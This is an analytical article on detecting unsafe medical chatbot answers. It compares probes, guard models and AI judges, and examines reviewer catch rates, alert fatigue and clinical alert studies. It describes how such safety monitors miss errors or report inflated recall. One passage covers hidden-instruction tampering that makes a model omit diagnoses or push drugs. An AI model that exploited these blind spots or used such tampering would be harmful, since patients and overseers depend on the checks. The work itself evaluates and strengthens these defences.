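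Many developers use AI judges as labellers because clinicians are expensive. Ren compared five such judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. Llama-4 Maverick agreed with the physicians' consensus 89% of the time, but always answering "met" would have scored 85%. It caught only 45% of the criteria that physicians marked as not met. When a criterion names something the answer should contain, a judge this lenient misses omissions. GPT-5 caught 82% of the unmet criteria, but it also rejected 30% of those physicians marked as met.

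Labelling errors overstate recall most when the detector tends to miss the same unsafe answers as the labeller. Suppose 500 answers are unsafe and the labeller recognises 400 of them. If the detector flags 320 of those 400 at the chosen threshold, its recall appears to be 80%. But if it flags only 30 of the 100 that the labeller missed, its true recall is 350 out of 500, or 70%.

*CARE* tested the effect of missing labels by deleting some from the calibration data. Deleting a fifth of the hallucination labels at random raised the share of consultation summaries with an unflagged hallucination from 12.2% to 14.7%, still within the limit. But when the deleted labels were mostly for hallucinations that the detector also accepted as true, the share rose from 12.8% to 27.1% on one hospital's discharge summaries. This second test was deliberately pessimistic, but the risk is real when the labeller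 and detector are models from the same company. On the consultation summaries, GPT-5 as labeller missed 19 hallucinations that clinicians had found, and GPT-5-mini as detector gave 7 of them its safest possible score.

### Why misses stay invisible

Reviewers who read only flagged answers can measure a flag's precision but not its recall. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, because whether anyone verifies a case depends on the result of the test under study.

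Ren's evaluation has the same gap as the earlier check of donated ChatGPT conversations. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, re-examined the 31 answers that an AI judge had marked as dangerous and classified about 4 as false alarms, but nobody re-examined the answers that the judge had not marked.

For Flag B, the hospital's log would contain 1,977 flagged answers, 400 of them unsafe, but none of the 100 unsafe answers the flag missed. Recall calculated from the log would therefore be 100%. If patients complained about four of the misses, the calculated recall would be 99%.

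Recalibrating on the log is dangerous because all 400 unsafe answers in it score above the old threshold. A new threshold that catches 80% of them catches 320 of the 500 that exist, a recall of 64%. A second round on the new log would lower recall to 51%, and each time the developer could report having set the threshold at 80% recall.

### Sampling the unflagged answers

To estimate recall in use, clinicians can read some answers that the detector didn't flag, preferably mixed with flagged ones so that they don't know which are which. Flag B leaves 8,023 answers unflagged, 100 of them unsafe. A random sample of 400 would contain about five of these. Finding five would be compatible with a rate of 0.4% to 2.9%, or about 33 to 232 misses among all the unflagged answers. Since the flag caught 400 unsafe answers, its recall could be from about 63% to 92%.

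This range is wide given how much the reviewers read, but it rules out the 100% in the log. A sample of 2,000 that contained 25 unsafe answers would narrow the range to between 73% and 86%, though the reviewers would have to read twice as much.

Stratified sampling can estimate recall more precisely with the same 400 reviews. The hospital divides the unflagged answers into bands by risk score and samples more heavily from the band just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. Suppose reviewers read 200 of the 1,000 highest-scoring unflagged answers and find 18 unsafe, then read 200 of the other 7,023 and find none. Each answer in the first sample represents five, so the estimate is 90 misses and a recall of 82%. A likelihood-based 95% interval for recall runs from about 71% to 88%, 17 points wide instead of 29.

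The improvement depends on the misses being concentrated near the threshold. Each answer in the second sample represents 35 answers, so finding one unsafe answer in it would raise the estimated number of misses from 90 to 125. Under the normal-curve model, the top third of Flag B's unflagged answers would contain only about three-quarters of its misses, and the best division of 400 reviews between that third and the rest would reduce the standard error by only a tenth. Skipping the low scores would make the estimate look precise, but it would leave out the unsafe answers that the detector scored lowest.

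A hospital can also use the sampled answers to recalibrate the threshold, provided it weights each one by the number of answers it represents. In the simple random sample, each unsafe answer found counts as about 20. A hospital that reads 400 unflagged answers a month can pool them into a sample of 2,000 after five months, as long as the medical model isn't replaced in the meantime.

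## How well do current detectors find unsafe medical answers?

Published medical detectors have a recall of about 20% to 70% when they are allowed to flag one in ten sound items. Under the normal-curve model, Flag B's detector would catch about 70% at that false-positive rate, so it is roughly as good as the best of them. None comes close to Flag A, which catches 80% while flagging less than 1% of safe answers. Most of the published detectors look for wrong or invented statements, which may or may not be harmful.

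Current detectors differ mainly in the signal they use. Some compare several answers to the same question, some read the medical model's internal values, and some have a second model judge the text.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

A disagreement detector works like the semantic entropy that Phillips and colleagues tested. It groups repeated answers to the same question and calculates the entropy of the groups:

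entropy = −Σ (share of answers in a group × natural log of that share)

Ten matching answers have an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split has 0.61, and an even split has 0.69. The method needs no labelled examples, but the model must write ten extra answers for each answer the method scores.

*Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven open models, following a preregistered plan. It measured how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones, and how much accuracy rose when the system withheld the half of the answers with the most disagreement. The paper has not yet passed peer review.

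| Dataset | Task | ROC-AUC | Gain in accuracy on the answers kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongHealth | Questions about long patient records | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research questions | 0.69 | 10.3 points |
| PubMedQA | Questions about research abstracts | 0.58 | 4.9 points |
| MIMIC-IV-ED | Where emergency patients went next | 0.56 | 4.3 points |

Neither measure gives the precision or recall of a flag. Under the normal-curve model, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.73 would flag about half of the right answers to catch 80% of the wrong ones, and one with a ROC-AUC of 0.56 would flag almost three-quarters. A random detector would flag 80%. These estimates may be optimistic, because ten samples produce few distinct scores. If a model repeats more than a fifth of its wrong answers identically all ten times, no threshold reaches 80% recall without flagging every answer.

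The accuracy gains are easier to interpret, but only for someone who knows the overall error rate. If withholding half of the answers lowers the error rate among the rest by 10.2 points, the withheld half must have an error rate 10.2 points above average. The recall at a review load of 50% is then:

recall = 1/2 + gain / (2 × error rate)

With a gain of 10.2 points, recall would be 67% if 30% of answers were wrong and 76% if 20% were. Choosing half of the answers at random would catch 50% of the wrong ones.

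The method did worst on the emergency cases because the models were almost as consistent when they were wrong as when they were right. On average, 83% of the repeated answers agreed when the model was right and 79% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 77% on LongHealth. Eryılmaz and colleagues conclude that checking for disagreement catches arbitrary errors but misses confident, repeatable ones, which they consider the most worrying clinically. Wind and colleagues found a similar pattern in their radiology study, where the models were slightly more consistent on high-risk errors than on wrong answers in general.

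Disagreement was still more useful as a warning than as a way to improve the answers. Taking a majority vote over the ten samples changed accuracy by only 0.15 points. Prompting the models to reason more carefully didn't reliably help either. In 176 comparisons with a plain prompt, these prompts did significantly better in 52 and significantly worse in 54.

### How the signal varies between specialties

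*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) compared several such signals on 1,810 exam questions from eleven specialties, using ten open models. Entropy over ten sampled answers was the strongest signal overall. It clearly beat the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, and also beat asking the model how confident it was. But how well it separated right from wrong answers varied by specialty and question type, and it was weaker on the types the models found hardest, such as questions about procedures.

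The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, had the best separation although it was among the least accurate. It got only about half of the obstetrics and gynaecology questions right, but its wrong answers tended to be inconsistent. Some larger models made fewer errors but were more confident in them. A disagreement flag may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors after a hospital upgrades its medical model.

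The error rate also varied widely within a single model. Llama-3.1-70B got 7.5% of the clinical psychology questions wrong, 25% of those on infectious diseases and 66% of those on speech and language pathology, where every model did little better than guessing. If a flag had Flag B's recall and false-positive rate in all three specialties, its precision would be 28%, 62% and 90% respectively, so a single precision figure for the whole exam would mislead all three departments.

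Repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, so Testoni and Calixto also tried a signal that needs only one answer, using two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They measured the length of the reasoning and counted its self-directed questions and uses of "Wait". A simple regression on these three measures performed nearly as well as entropy over ten samples. Unlike entropy, the regression needs labelled answers for training, and they trained it on 40% of the same question sets that supplied the test.

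Disagreement between a model's repeated answers is much harder to use on a chatbot's reply to a patient, which may contain twenty separate claims, than on an exam question with one right answer. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) adapted the method by having the model rewrite the text from just before each name, number or date and checking whether the new versions agreed. The ROC-AUC was 0.81 to 0.91 on trivia questions but 0.60 to 0.65 on long answers to HealthBench questions.

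### Reading the model's internal values

Obeso and colleagues developed a better detector for these long answers. It reads the model's internal values as the model writes. Like the hallucination detector of Vankadaru and colleagues, it uses a weighted sum of these values, but it estimates the probability that each token (a word or part of a word) belongs to an invented detail. Each name, date, quantity or citation gets the highest probability among its tokens. To train the detector, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each such detail and label it as supported or not.

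The simplest version, a linear probe, leaves the medical model unchanged. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also adds a small set of trained weights to the model, which can slightly change what the model writes. Neither was trained on HealthBench questions.

| Detector on HealthBench answers | Llama-3.1-8B: ROC-AUC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate | Llama-3.3-70B: ROC-AUC | Recall at a 10% false-positive rate |
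| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | 0.65 | 24% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.86 | 58% | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 68% | 0.91 | 71% |

A reader can use recall at a fixed false-positive rate to calculate precision for any share of invented details. If 5% of the details were invented, about 27% of the best probe's flags would be correct.

But these figures are per detail, and a hospital reviews whole answers. If an answer contains 20 correct details and the detector has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. To flag only 10% of such answers, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5% per detail, and its recall would be lower than 71%. In practice the errors probably cluster in certain answers, so fewer answers would have a false alarm, but the 10% rate for details still can't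 be used as the rate for answers.

The labels are also imperfect, which limits how accurately a probe can be measured against them. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia, their labelling method found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors. The probe also targets invented details, so it could easily miss the warfarin answer, in which the drugs are real and only the advice is dangerous. Obeso and colleagues consider the performance insufficient for high-stakes use.

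A probe trained on one model's answers usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of ROC-AUC when it scored another model's answers. This is encouraging for hospitals that change models often, because it is evidence that a probe ranks answers nearly as well after the change. A threshold chosen for the old model could still be wrong for the new one.

### A detector trained on medical harm

SingProbe-Med is closer to a safety flag because its training examples include dangerous recommendations. Cui, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built it at the Chinese company Ant Group to monitor AntAngelMed, a medical model with 100 billion parameters, and describe it in *SingProbe Technical Report*. As the model writes, SingProbe-Med produces one score for whether the text so far contains a clinically important claim and another for whether the answer is heading towards harmful advice. The second score counts only if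 the first passes a threshold. Together, the scores reach a ROC-AUC of 0.853, compared with 0.828 for the harm score alone.

Cui and colleagues used development data to choose thresholds for three limits on the false-positive rate, then measured recall and precision on new cases without changing the thresholds. The last two columns below apply those results to the stream of 10,000 answers, assuming each false-positive rate was at its limit.

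| Limit on false-positive rate | Recall | Published precision | Precision at a 5% base rate | Unsafe answers missed, out of 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 51.7% | 92.3% | 21% | 242 |
| 5% | 32.4% | 93.9% | 25% | 338 |
| 1% | 12.0% | 96.8% | 39% | 440 |

The detector's 92% precision can't be compared directly with Flag B's 83%, because the test set must have contained a far larger share of harmful answers than a real stream. Solving the precision formula for the base rate, under the same assumption, gives 70% or 71% for each of the three rows. At the loosest limit, the detector would miss nearly half of the unsafe answers on the stream and raise 950 false alarms.

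Higher recall is possible, but with more false alerts. Each alert in the finished system starts a procedure that steers the model's next words, and the published results allow an estimate of how often it starts. Steering changed 25.03% of all erroneous answers to acceptable or uncertain ones, and 30.27% of the erroneous answers where it started. If steering changes nothing where it doesn't start, it started on 25.03/30.27, or 83%, of erroneous answers. It spoiled 1.84% of all safe answers and 6.78% of those where it started, so by the same calculation it started on 27% of safe answers. A second version of the steering gives the same two percentages.

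The detector seems to have run at about 83% recall with a 27% false-positive rate. On the stream, it would miss about 86 unsafe answers and raise roughly 2,600 false alarms, so its precision would be 14%. The normal-curve model predicts a similar false-positive rate, 29%, from the ROC-AUC and that recall.

False alarms may be less common on ordinary questions. The same system started steering on only 4.7% of HealthBench examples, and on none of the examples from tests of mathematics, writing and general instructions. Safe answers that are easier to recognize as safe would explain this, but it is unclear how many harmful HealthBench answers the system caught.

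The detector's training covered wrong doses, drugs unsuitable for particular patients and treatments that don't fit the condition, with separate categories for skin diseases. It had no category for missing warnings, so these results provide little evidence about omissions. The detector's main advantage is speed, since it adds an estimated 0.06 seconds to an answer that takes 37 seconds to write, while a disagreement detector needs ten more answers.

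### The same precision test on a smaller detector

At 80% recall, the precision of Vankadaru and colleagues' hallucination detector was much higher for Meditron than for Llama-3.1, but so was the share of wrong answers. Together, the precision, recall and share of wrong answers imply false-positive rates of about 34% for Meditron and 24% for Llama-3.1. If 5% of each model's answers were wrong, precision would be 11% for Meditron and 15% for Llama-3.1, so detection would be better for Llama-3.1 despite its lower published precision.

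### Turning internal values into words

Most probes return only a number. Hauke and colleagues instead had a second model describe the internal values in ordinary language, and an AI judge then read the description without seeing the original question. They looked for tampering, in which someone hides an instruction in the tested model's input, for example to make it leave out a disease or recommend a particular drug. They ran the main test on Gemma-3-27B, a general-purpose model from Google.

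The judge flagged 14% to 98% of tampered text cases from the descriptions, depending on the type of tampering, but only 0% to 24% when it read just the model's answers. Two physicians who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of those in which the model had been made to leave out a disease. Internal values can therefore reveal at least some deliberate omissions that are invisible in the text. These results don't show whether internal values would also reveal an accidentally omitted warning, because in that case there is no hidden instruction to find.

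The judge flagged 1 of 50 clean cases (2%) in each of the two tasks. If one input in 1,000 has been tampered with, then even at the best recall, 98%, the judge would raise about 20 false alarms for every tampered input, a precision of 4.7%. Fifty clean cases are also too few to establish the false-alarm rate. One false alarm in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 10.6%, which corresponds to a precision from 66% to below 1%.

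For half of the judge's flags to be right, its false-positive rate would have to be below 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean cases with no false alarms. There is already some evidence that the rate varies between models. On Llama-3.3-70B, the judge flagged 3 of 50 clean cases in one task and 6 of 50 in the other. In the second task, it also flagged 6 of 50 cases with one type of tampering, the same rate as for clean cases.

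### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. It works on the finished answer, so a hospital can use one without access to the medical model's internal values. *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical guard model in three sizes (4, 9 and 27 billion parameters). The model takes an answer and what is known about the patient as input, then outputs a verdict and a reason.

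The designers trained the guard on the kinds of checks a careful reviewer would make. In one example, an answer uses a guideline on statins to justify treating a patient whose cholesterol is above the range the guideline covers. The treatment might still be right, but the stated reason is wrong. To catch this, the guard has to find the guideline and compare its conditions with the patient's results.

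Three of the benchmark's eleven subsets involve images. In one case the answer attributes a value from a laboratory report to the wrong test, and in another it reports free air on a CT scan that shows none. A guard that reads only the answer couldn't detect either error, because both statements are plausible on their own.

The report's main results are mean F1 scores of 82.3%, 82.4% and 87.4% for the three sizes. These support a ranking on that benchmark, with the largest model first. They don't determine how many unsafe answers a flag would miss, because very different combinations of precision and recall give the same F1. The table shows three combinations that give 87.4% on a single test set, assuming half of it is unsafe.

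| Precision on the test set | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 78% | 0% | 100% |
| 87.4% | 87.4% | 12.6% | 27% |
| 78% | 100% | 29% | 15% |

The first guard would miss about 110 of the 500 unsafe answers in the stream and raise no false alarms, while the third would miss none but raise more than 2,700. F1 also depends on the share of unsafe cases. On a test set that is 70% unsafe, a program that flags everything scores 82.4%, the same as the middle-sized guard's mean. A mean over eleven subsets is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of unsafe cases in each.

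When unsafe answers are rare, a detector can have high accuracy but a much lower F1. Cui and colleagues let a general model answer freely on three safety tests and checked their general-purpose safety detector, SingProbe, against the votes of three other detectors. Accuracy averaged 96%, but F1 averaged only 0.65. They attribute this largely to the small number of unsafe answers, which means a few false alarms can lower precision sharply.

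LingSante MedGuard's "Unsafe" label is also broader than the definition used for the stream. It covers harm to the patient, breaches of professional rules and medical ethics, and cases where missing information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. Suppose an answer recommends the usual dose of a drug to a patient whose kidney function is unknown. The guard could correctly mark it unsafe even if the patient's kidneys are fine and the dose would do no harm. This is a sensible policy for a cautious reviewer, but it raises the base rate, so the guard's precision can't be compared directly with that of a detector trained only on harmful answers.

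### AI judges

The simplest judge is the medical model itself. Obeso and colleagues asked two Llama models whether sentences in their own answers contained a hallucination. On trivia the ROC-AUC was 0.81 to 0.89, but on long factual answers it was only 0.58 to 0.68, even though half the test sentences were wrong and the models were given the whole conversation. Training them for this task helped only slightly. The probes did much better on the same sentences, so the models' internal values contained information about errors that their yes-or-no answers didn't reflect.

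A separate judge with a more structured task can do better. Fox and colleagues tested a judge that lists facts. If 5% of clinical notes had an omission, its precision would be about 25%, slightly above Flag B's 20% on the stream. However, it would miss 63% of the omissions, compared with Flag B's miss rate of 20%.

The most promising result for a judge comes from the study of evidence-sufficiency prompting, where precision was roughly 20% at nearly full recall. This is also the only one of these results from a sample with a realistic base rate of unsafe answers, roughly 2% to 7%. At that precision and base rate, the judge would have flagged somewhere between 8% and 30% of the safe answers. If the share was near 8%, the judge would be clearly better than Flag B. But the sample had only six to eight unsafe answers, and even a judge that caught seven out of seven could have a true recall of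 65%.

### What each test reported

In the table, "faults" means whatever the detector was built to detect, from wrong exam answers to tampered inputs. Only three results include precision at a stated recall, and two of those come from tests in which at least a fifth of the answers were faulty.

| Detector | Signal | Share of faults in the test | Main measure | Precision at a stated recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
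| Eryılmaz and colleagues | Disagreement among ten answers | Varies by dataset | ROC-AUC 0.56 to 0.73 | No |
| Testoni and Calixto | Disagreement, or wording of the reasoning | 7% to 73%, by model and specialty | ROC-AUC and calibration | No |
| Obeso and colleagues | Internal values | Not given with the results | ROC-AUC, and recall at a 10% false-positive rate | No, but it can be calculated for any base rate |
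| Vankadaru and colleagues | Internal values | 21% for Llama-3.1, 56% for Meditron | ROC-AUC, and precision at four levels of recall | About 47% and 75% at 80% recall |
| SingProbe-Med (Cui and colleagues) | Internal values | About 70%, by calculation | ROC-AUC 0.853, and recall at three false-positive limits | 92% at 52% recall |
| Hauke and colleagues | Internal values turned into words | Two-thirds, by design | Share of tampered and clean cases flagged | No |
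| *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* | Guard model reading text and images | Varies by subset | Mean F1 of 82.3% to 87.4% | No |
| Fox and colleagues | AI judge with a list of facts | Half, by design | Share of flawed and clean notes flagged | No, but it can be calculated for any base rate |
| Study of evidence-sufficiency prompting | AI judge | Roughly 2% to 7% | Counts of unsafe answers caught and false alarms | About 20% at nearly full recall, from six to eight unsafe answers |

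## What happens after an answer is flagged?

A flag protects a patient only if a reviewer reads the answer, sees what is wrong with it and stops or corrects it. Reviewers sometimes approve unsafe answers, so the detector's recall overstates how much harm the whole system prevents:

share of unsafe answers stopped = recall × catch rate

The catch rate is the share of flagged unsafe answers that reviewers stop. On the stream of 10,000 answers, Flag A and Flag B each flag 400 of the 500 unsafe ones. With a catch rate of 70%, reviewers stop 280 of those 400, or 56% of all 500. The other 220 unsafe answers reach patients, 100 because the detector missed them and 120 because a reviewer let them through.

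Even a detector with perfect recall would solve less than half of this problem, because 150 unsafe answers would still get past the same reviewers. Adding a second reviewer for every flagged answer would raise the catch rate to 91% if the two people made unrelated mistakes, but it would double the reading. Any number of reviewers could stop at most the 400 answers that the detector flags.

### The review load in hours

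Flag B sends 1,977 of the 10,000 answers to reviewers, and Flag A sends 482. Assuming each answer takes two minutes to read, reviewers need about 66 hours for Flag B and 16 hours for Flag A. With Flag B, they find an unsafe answer roughly every ten minutes. Two minutes is probably too short for an answer that depends on what else the patient takes. If the service gives 10,000 answers a day, Flag B needs more than eight reviewers, each spending eight hours a day reading flagged answers.

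A reviewer who approved all of Flag B's flagged answers without reading them would be right 80% of the time. When most alerts are false, people give each one less attention and begin to dismiss the correct ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue.

Reviewer fatigue can cancel a gain in recall. Under the normal-curve model, lowering Flag B's threshold to reach 90% recall raises the review load to about 3,280 answers, or 109 hours. If the extra reading lowers reviewers' catch rate from 70% to below 62%, the system stops fewer unsafe answers than before. False alarms can therefore reduce safety as well as add to wage costs.

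### What sepsis alerts showed

Hospital staff already experience alert fatigue from software that flags patients. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into patient-record software that hundreds of US hospitals use. It scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Its false alarms use up clinicians' attention in the same way that false flags on AI answers do.

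*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model performed poorly across 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of them with sepsis. Its ROC-AUC was 0.63, and it raised alerts on 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) gives the recall as 33% and the precision as 12%. An alert therefore raised a patient's probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%.

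Epic had reported better results. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to how Epic had labeled sepsis cases. Epic had used billing codes, which the researchers thought were too imprecise.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. They compared the sites using each site's threshold for 60% recall, so their main results include precision at a fixed recall.

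| Health system | Base rate | ROC-AUC | Precision at 60% recall | Alerts per correct alert, 12 hours ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 20% | 21 |

At the same recall, the first version's precision was 7% to 14%, so the update was an improvement. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but sepsis was rarest there, so precision was higher elsewhere. The threshold that gave 60% recall ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory on a scale of 0 to 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could have had a very different recall.

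The last two columns differ because the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. The precision column counts each patient once, however many alerts that patient triggers. The last column, which is closer to what a nurse experiences, counts every score above the threshold, and a score is correct only if sepsis follows within 12 hours.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 31,951 hospital stays around Boston. Precision was 14.5% when they counted each stay once, but about 4% when they counted each prediction separately, or 24 false alerts for every true one. To reduce alert fatigue, many hospitals mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, ROC-AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than chance.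 They think muting after early false alarms blocked later alerts that would have been correct. A chatbot operator who muted repeated flags within one long conversation could have the same problem.

Neither of the 2026 studies shows whether staff ignored more alerts where precision was lower. In Boston the model ran silently, so no clinician saw its alerts.

### How clinicians respond to red alerts

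Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, tracked how clinicians responded to alerts. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit and marks each stage green, yellow or red. A red alert is a pop-up that clinicians have to acknowledge, but they can then continue without changing anything. AI Consult flags clinicians' decisions, not AI answers, so its error rates don't apply to a detector that flags AI answers. The clinicians' behaviour is still informative because they had to decide how to respond to a software warning.

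*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have received. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit came from then rated a sample of the notes. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the other half.

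The first month had gone much worse. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the group that saw no alerts. One infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool raised several red alerts recommending a breathing assessment and oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts didn't display reliably at that stage.

Penda reviewed the red alerts and judged them generally good, so false alarms were not the main reason visits were left in red. But the software was slow, and some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Penda sped up the tool, coached staff to write notes during the visit and told clinicians how their response to red alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits left in red then fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group. The reduction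 in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%. Better alerts may explain part of the gain, because Penda was still adjusting the tool's instructions in the first month.

Penda had to limit the number of alerts. In early tests, the tool raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. Korom and colleagues say these alerts weren't unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' way of working too much, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. The alerts also took time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it.

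The study may overstate the benefit. OpenAI paid for it and took part in the analysis. Penda also coached clinicians to clear red alerts, which encourages them to agree with the AI even when it is wrong. The measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 21.5%, when GPT-4.1 rated the notes instead of physicians. Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write notes that score well with a language model.

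A later randomised trial at Penda added no incentives to follow the alerts. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), had experts review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The experts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered 716 of the clinicians' 1,000 responses unjustified. Clinicians followed none of the advice in only 232 cases, so the experts must also have faulted many who followed part of it.

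If reviewers of flagged answers followed the same pattern, the catch rate would be about 20% counting only full compliance, or 77% counting partial compliance too. Good advice didn't guarantee a good response by either count, so a flag with 83% precision could still have a low catch rate.

Among the 9,347 patients analysed in the trial, treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. The notes, diagnoses and treatment plans did improve. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* cites a trial author's point that many primary care patients recover with little treatment, so even clearly better decisions may change outcomes only slightly.

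### When the reviewer trusts the AI

Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer suggests even when other evidence points against it, makes it harder for reviewers to disagree with an AI's flagged answer. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* describes a randomised study, published in *JAMA* in December 2023, that measured this effect in about 450 doctors, nurses and physician assistants. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some cases came with an AI prediction, and the researchers had deliberately biased some of these predictions, for example towards heart failure in overweight patients.

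| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Unbiased prediction | +2.9 points |
| Unbiased prediction with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased prediction | −11.3 points |
| Biased prediction with explanation | −9.1 points |

The biased predictions hurt clinicians' performance about four times as much as the unbiased ones helped it. On these figures, about 80% of the predictions shown without explanations would have to be unbiased for the benefit to offset the harm. Explanations barely helped, even when they revealed that the AI had relied on something irrelevant. Giving a reason with each flag may therefore help little, although a reason to doubt an answer may work better than a reason to believe it.

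The study predates most clinical use of language models. More recently, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier version of Penda's tool, which offered advice when clinicians asked for it, in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found that the tool had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them. Of those recommendations, 67 appeared in the clinician's final notes.

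Clinicians therefore kept out 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, or 42%, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 33% to 51%. This figure probably overstates how well they catch errors. They changed nothing after reading the advice in 62% of all encounters, so they may have kept out some harmful recommendations by ignoring the tool, without noticing anything wrong. If reviewers of Flag B's answers had a catch rate of 42%, the system would stop only 167 of the 500 unsafe answers.

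The Penda clinicians had no warning that a particular piece of advice might be harmful. A flag gives reviewers that warning, which should make them more suspicious, so their catch rate could well be higher than the clinicians'. But Flag B's warnings are wrong four times out of five, which gives reviewers a good reason to side with a fluent, confident answer. None of these studies measured a catch rate for flagged chatbot answers, so the 70% used above is an assumption.

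### When there is no flag

The opposite mistake is to treat an unflagged answer as a checked one. Korom and colleagues compared the tool's final colour for each part of a visit with the physicians' ratings:

| Part of the visit | Error rate, left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Investigations | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
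| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The green column shows the residual risk. For treatment, the error rate for green was half the rate for red, so the colour was informative, but a clinician who took green to mean "no errors" would have been wrong a third of the time. For investigations (the tests that clinicians ordered), the colour was not informative. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

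At first the tool showed nothing when it had no concerns, and clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda later added a green tick to save them time. The fix is sensible, but it makes the absence of a warning look like approval. The study doesn't show whether clinicians checked their work less carefully after seeing the tick. Since errors fell overall, any such harm was smaller than the tool's benefit.

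Patients are more exposed to false reassurance than clinicians because they have less knowledge to check an answer against. If reviewers were perfect, it would take a fivefold rise in trust to cancel Flag A's benefit. With imperfect reviewers, the factor is 1 / (1 − recall × catch rate), or about 2.3 at a catch rate of 70%. If a chatbot tells users "a clinician reviews risky answers", a much smaller rise in trust could therefore cancel the flag's benefit than you would expect from its recall alone.

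### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. Such review is attractive because clinicians have information that the software lacks. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer, Njeri, who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her find something she would otherwise have missed, but the software couldn't have listened to the child's heart.

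Clinicians can also overrule bad alerts. One clinician at Penda complained of red alerts for prescribing injections to patients who were vomiting everything they swallowed, even though the notes recorded the vomiting. In the randomised trial, independent reviewers linked none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, which supports the view that AI advice can be reasonably safe when clinicians keep the final decision. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about rare harms.

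Toro-Tobon and colleagues reply that this makes doctors, who are already short of time and attention, responsible for the safety of systems they can't inspect. They give the example of a thyroid lump that a doctor considers harmless but an AI tool marks as probable cancer. Accepting the AI's finding may lead to unnecessary treatment. But a doctor who overrules it has to write a justification, reassure the patient and risk blame if the AI was right, and so has more to lose personally by overruling the warning than by accepting it, even when it is probably false.

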